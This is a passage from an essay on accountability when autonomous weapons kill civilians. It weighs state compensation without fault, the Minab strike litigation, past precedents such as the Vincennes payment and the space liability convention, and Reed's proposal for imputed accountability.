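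The mission's finding concerns the United States as a state and doesn't identify a person who knew of the risk. Its account of the intelligence also differs from that of the unnamed officials, who described an old label that nobody had corrected. Both accounts could be true, but they give investigators different people to question. If the target's file relied on a report that a commander was present, investigators should question whoever made and verified that report. If it relied on the old label, they need to know who maintained the database and who should have passed on the analyst's remarks from 2019. Reporting has not established who approved the target, and the head of Central Command ordered the investigation into his own command's strike. Publishing the file therefore matters more here than it would after an independent inquiry.

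### When no individual is at fault

Suppose the inquiry into boat 4 finds that everyone was competent and careful, and that the software failed in a way no reasonable test would have caught. The fisherman is still dead and his family has lost its income. The state could compensate them, since its liability doesn't depend on convicting anyone.

In practice, families find it hard to make a foreign state pay. Courts in one country usually cannot hear claims about another country's military acts, and the International Court of Justice confirmed this in 2012 even for war crimes committed by German forces in the Second World War. Iran allows such claims against states that it believes have allowed them against Iran. The Iranian newspaper Tehran Times reports in *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US* that a court heard the families' claim for damages in November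 2026, and that the defendants neither appeared nor submitted a defence. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, summarising an Iranian state broadcaster's report in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), adds that Iran has begun proceedings in the United States and four European countries. A judgment in Tehran may establish a public record, but it is unlikely to lead to payment.

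Governments sometimes pay without admitting liability. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Eight years later, the United States agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the families of the Iranian victims while denying any legal obligation to do so, and no court ruled on who had done wrong.

In 2016, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a firmer arrangement. States would owe compensation for "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of war, including unintended violations by autonomous weapons. This would close part of the gap, but the family would still have to show a violation. It is debatable whether an unforeseeable error counts as one if every reasonable precaution was taken. A 1972 convention on space avoids this difficulty by making a state that launches an object liable for any damage the object causes on the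 ground, even if no one was careless. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. States accepted this rule for accidents they expected to be rare. They would probably resist it for weapons, but a navy could apply it to its own boats without waiting for a treaty.

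In *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, Reed seeks more than payment. She argues that people everywhere demand a reckoning when someone is killed, and that three existing kinds of accountability may fail to provide one. A person may be unable to explain what a weapon learned to do. Investigators and courts may lack reliable procedures, since many states have no proper system for reviewing new weapons. Governments may prefer loose rules to gain an advantage over one another. Reed therefore proposes imputing accountability, which means holding a person or institution accountable for a violation they did not necessarily commit.

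Reed's argument identifies a real need, because a payment from the treasury doesn't oblige anyone to explain the death. But she sets out no procedure and accepts that a credible mechanism would be hard to achieve. Someone would have to decide who imputes accountability, to whom, by what test and with what consequences. She is also unclear about whether fault is necessary. The managers in her example are liable for accidents because they did not reasonably ensure compliance with safety rules, which is a failure of their own. She also writes of placing the violation on someone "who can be deemed culpable". If that person is culpable, ordinary accountability may be enough. If not, the hardest part of the proposal is justifying why they should be treated as culpable, which her wording leaves unexplained.

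The main objection to both remedies is that they leave individuals unpunished. A ministry can compensate a dead fisherman's family from next year's budget, and the officer who signed the plan may never notice. To the family, the money can look like a price for killing him. Commanders also learn what their superiors will tolerate, and if every death ends in a payment and a new procedure, they have less reason to ask awkward questions before signing.

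Punishing someone who did nothing wrong is unjust, however great the loss. Punishment expresses blame, and Vass doesn't deserve blame for an error nobody could have foreseen. Punishing Vass would also teach operators to protect themselves instead of reporting mistakes. But this argument applies only after a serious search for fault. The Kabul and Minab cases are troubling mainly because the public can't see whether the search was thorough. A government that says "no individual was at fault" should have to publish its reasons, removing only the details an enemy could use.

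Accountability can also take forms less severe than prison. Navies often remove captains after a serious accident without convicting them of anything, because command is a position of trust and not a right. Removal can still be harsh on a blameless officer, so it is fair only if she accepted beforehand that she could be removed without being at fault, and had the authority to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

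The harbour navy could write a limited form of imputation into its rules before the next patrol. It would pay for civilian deaths caused by its boats even if no one was careless, and the money would come from the programme's own budget so that the officials who run it bear the cost. It would also name a senior official who must explain each death to the family in person, publish the findings by a fixed date and report a year later on whether the fault has been repaired. That official would be punished for missing the date or leaving the fault in place, but not for the death itself.
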